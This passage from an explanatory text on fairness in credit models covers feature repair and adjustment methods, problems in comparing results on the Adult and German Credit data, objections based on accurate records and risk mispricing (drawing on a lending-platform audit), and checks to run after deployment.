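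Chance could explain many of the smaller changes, such as those of 0.02 or 0.04, but is unlikely to explain the large rise for gradient boosting. Each test set had 100 people, about 19 of them aged 25 or under, so one extra approval raised the young group's approval rate by about 5 percentage points. The ratios typically varied by about 0.1 between splits, which suggests a standard error of roughly 0.03 for each average.

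The stable accuracy is weak evidence that repair was harmless. Predicting the favourable outcome for everyone would be 70% accurate, because 70% of the people in the data have it. The models were only slightly more accurate than this before the repair, so their accuracy couldn't fall far unless they became worse than a rule that ignores every feature.

Repairing one influential feature can reduce accuracy considerably. In De-Diego and colleagues' simulation with two groups of equal size, repairing one of five features raised logistic regression's ratio from 0.45 to 0.76 but reduced its accuracy from 82% to 75%.

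### Adjusting a feature instead of removing it

Sharma proposes a "feature adjuster" for features that fail his distributional proxy test. It adds a correction to each person's value:

adjusted value = original value + g(the person's other features)

The function g is a small neural network or a set of decision trees. Training chooses g to minimise

M² + λ_c × (average squared correction)

where M is a smooth approximation to the highest group share in any region of the feature. A high λ_c keeps the corrections small, and a low one allows larger corrections that hide the group better. The training uses people's group labels, but applying the adjuster to a new applicant does not.

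He tried it on the Californian income data described earlier, in which education only just counted as a proxy for the census category "some other race alone". The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Removing education reduced the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Some of his results with the neural network are below, with the gain in AUC measured against removal:

| Treatment of education | Highest group share | Gain in AUC | Share of the gain kept |
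|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.294 | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Adjust, λ_c = 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Adjust, λ_c = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Adjust, λ_c = 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 | 51% |
| Add random noise | 0.256 | 0.0011 | 11% |
| Remove | 0.114 | 0 | 0% |

The threshold was 0.28, so the mildest of these adjustments was enough to pass the test. Random noise lowered the group share less and removed most of education's predictive value. The amounts involved were small, however, because education added only about 0.01 to the AUC.

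In simulated data with more useful proxies, leaving the feature in raised the AUC by 0.042 to 0.051. The adjusted feature passed the test in every case and kept 68% to 88% of that gain with the neural network and 79% to 90% with decision trees.

Even if an adjusted feature passes a single-feature test, the later model may still have access to the original information. The model receives the adjusted feature along with all the others, and g depends only on those others, so a sufficiently flexible model could compute the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. In principle, the full set of features still predicts the group exactly as well as before, which may be one reason so much accuracy remains.

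Sharma acknowledges that his method addresses only simple proxies. The adjuster may help a lender whose reviewers judge features one by one, but it will not necessarily make approval rates more equal.

### Why results on the same data can't be compared

Experiments on the Adult data can answer different questions because they repair different columns. Feldman and colleagues repaired every ordered column and discarded unordered ones such as relationship and occupation. Del Barrio and colleagues used age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. Langbridge and colleagues' first method repaired only age and weekly hours, separately for each level of education.

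A developer therefore can't infer from a ratio of 1 on five numeric columns what would happen with the relationship column included. Leaving that column out makes repair look more effective, because "husband" and "wife" reveal the sex of about 45% of the people. Repairing fewer columns can also make a method look more accurate because it changes less of the data.

The measures also differ. Classing everyone in the Adult data as a low earner gives an accuracy of about 76% but a utility of only 50% on Feldman and colleagues' scale. On the German Credit data, Feldman and colleagues found that full repair made the data useless, while De-Diego and colleagues found almost no loss. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups repaired different columns and measured the loss differently.

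Comparing fairness methods on the same measure can still be misleading if their classifiers differ. Feldman and colleagues report that, at any chosen level of fairness, some version of their repair was more accurate than earlier methods, whose results they took from another paper. But their logistic regression was already fairer and more accurate than that paper's version before any repair, perhaps because they gave both outcomes equal weight during training. Some of the apparent advantage of repair therefore came from the classifier.

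A fair comparison would use the same columns, classifier, training and test records, and measures throughout. It should also include a version with all the columns a real model would use, even if the method can repair only some of them.

### Repaired values and accurate records

One objection to repair is that it puts false information in a person's file. In the first example, full repair turns an income of 30 into 25 for one applicant and 35 for another. If the lender rejects the first applicant for having too low an income, that applicant can reasonably reply that the figure is wrong.

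The lender can avoid part of this problem by storing the original and repaired values in separate columns. Staff would use the original value to check whether an applicant can afford the payments, to correct errors and to answer questions about the file. The model would use the repaired value only to rank applicants, and the lender would label that column as a relative score, not an income.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the repaired value still affects the decision. An honest explanation would have to mention the repair, and an affordability check based on original incomes could bring back some of the gap. The lender could raise only the disadvantaged group's values, as in the income row of the five-feature table. Nobody's recorded income would then fall, but the lender would approve more people whose actual incomes are below its usual cut-off.

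The objection is weaker for a feature like the card limit, where past discrimination has made an accurate record a poor measure of the customer.

### When a blind model misjudges risk

A second objection is that hiding group differences can make predictions less accurate for the people concerned. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a US online lending platform whose model did not use race or gender. The audit compared the annual return across groups on 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019. If a lender prices risk correctly and wants the same return from everyone, each group's loans should be about equally profitable.

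Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Men and Black borrowers therefore appear to have received relatively favourable prices.

A preference for safe borrowers can't explain the pattern. A lender that dislikes risk might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but this platform set some of its highest target returns for men and Black borrowers, who also left a larger share of what they borrowed unpaid.

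Coots and colleagues trace part of the pattern to underwriting that overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a model on the same features. They report that including race and gender would correct the errors but violate fair lending laws.

Full repair of every feature could make such errors worse. Suppose 6% of women and 10% of men default, and the groups are the same size. After full repair, a model's average prediction must be the same for both groups, so a model that is right on average for the whole population predicts an average of 8% for each. If loans are priced on these predictions, women pay too much and men too little. Unrepaired features associated with sex might have let the model come closer to the true rates.

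The lender has good reason not to repair every feature automatically. If a feature measures a real difference in ability to repay and the panel of domain experts considers it legitimate, leaving it alone gives the model a better chance of judging both groups correctly. If the panel wants to remove the difference anyway, the lender should count the resulting errors as a drawback of that choice and estimate whom they will affect.

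The audit is less informative about repairs that correct distorted records. If women's recorded incomes understate how reliably they repay, an unrepaired model may overestimate their risk, and raising those incomes could reduce the error. The audit also covers only one platform, infers race and gender from names and addresses, and measures returns only on loans that the platform made. Another lender would have to check in its own data whether its model overestimates or underestimates each group's risk.

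### Checks after repair

The developers should first rerun the tests on repaired records that they didn't use to design the repair. In the five-feature example, raising women's incomes by 6 reduces the gap from 1 standard deviation to 0.4, and the AUC for sex from 0.76 to 0.61. If income and card limit have a correlation of 0.6 within each sex, the two features together give an AUC of 0.77 before the repair and 0.64 after it, which is still higher than for income alone. The developers should also include the features they decided to leave in these tests, since a model will use those too.

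They should then train trial models and compare approval rates. A repair can go too far. Feldman and colleagues found that some partially repaired data sets gave ratios above 1, meaning that the previously disadvantaged group received favourable predictions more often. They count this as unfair to the other group.

Results for one protected attribute can hide a problem with another. Feldman and colleagues repaired the Adult data for sex and race together by treating white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women as separate groups. Utility fell by about as much as it did when they repaired for sex alone or race alone, whichever loss was larger. They measured fairness by comparing each of the other three groups with white men and averaging the three ratios. An average of 1 could come from ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, so a developer should look at each ratio.

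Once the model is in use, the lender should compare each group's actual defaults with the model's predictions. Comparing only the groups' default rates can mislead. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a risk below 10%, and most approved applicants have a risk of 2% in one group and 8% in the other. If the lender judged every risk correctly, each group's default rate will be close to the predicted rate, but the two groups' rates will differ even though the lender applied the same standard to both. If prices vary with risk, the lender can also compare returns, as Coots and colleagues did.

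The record of the decision should include the original and repaired columns, the test results, the cut-offs, the panel's reasons and the name of the person who decided. It should also include a review date, because De-Diego and colleagues' method for repairing new data assumes that the distributions haven't changed, and a lender can't rely on that indefinitely.

For example, suppose women's average income rises from 40 to 45 while men's stays at 50. A repair that still adds 6 to women's incomes would raise their average to 51. With the cut-off at 45 and the same spread as before, the lender would approve 73% of women and 69% of men, a ratio of 1.05. The panel had accepted a difference of 4 units in men's favour, but the repair would now produce a difference of 1 unit in women's favour. A new population, a new source of data, a change in the law or a new use for the model should trigger a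 review before the scheduled date.
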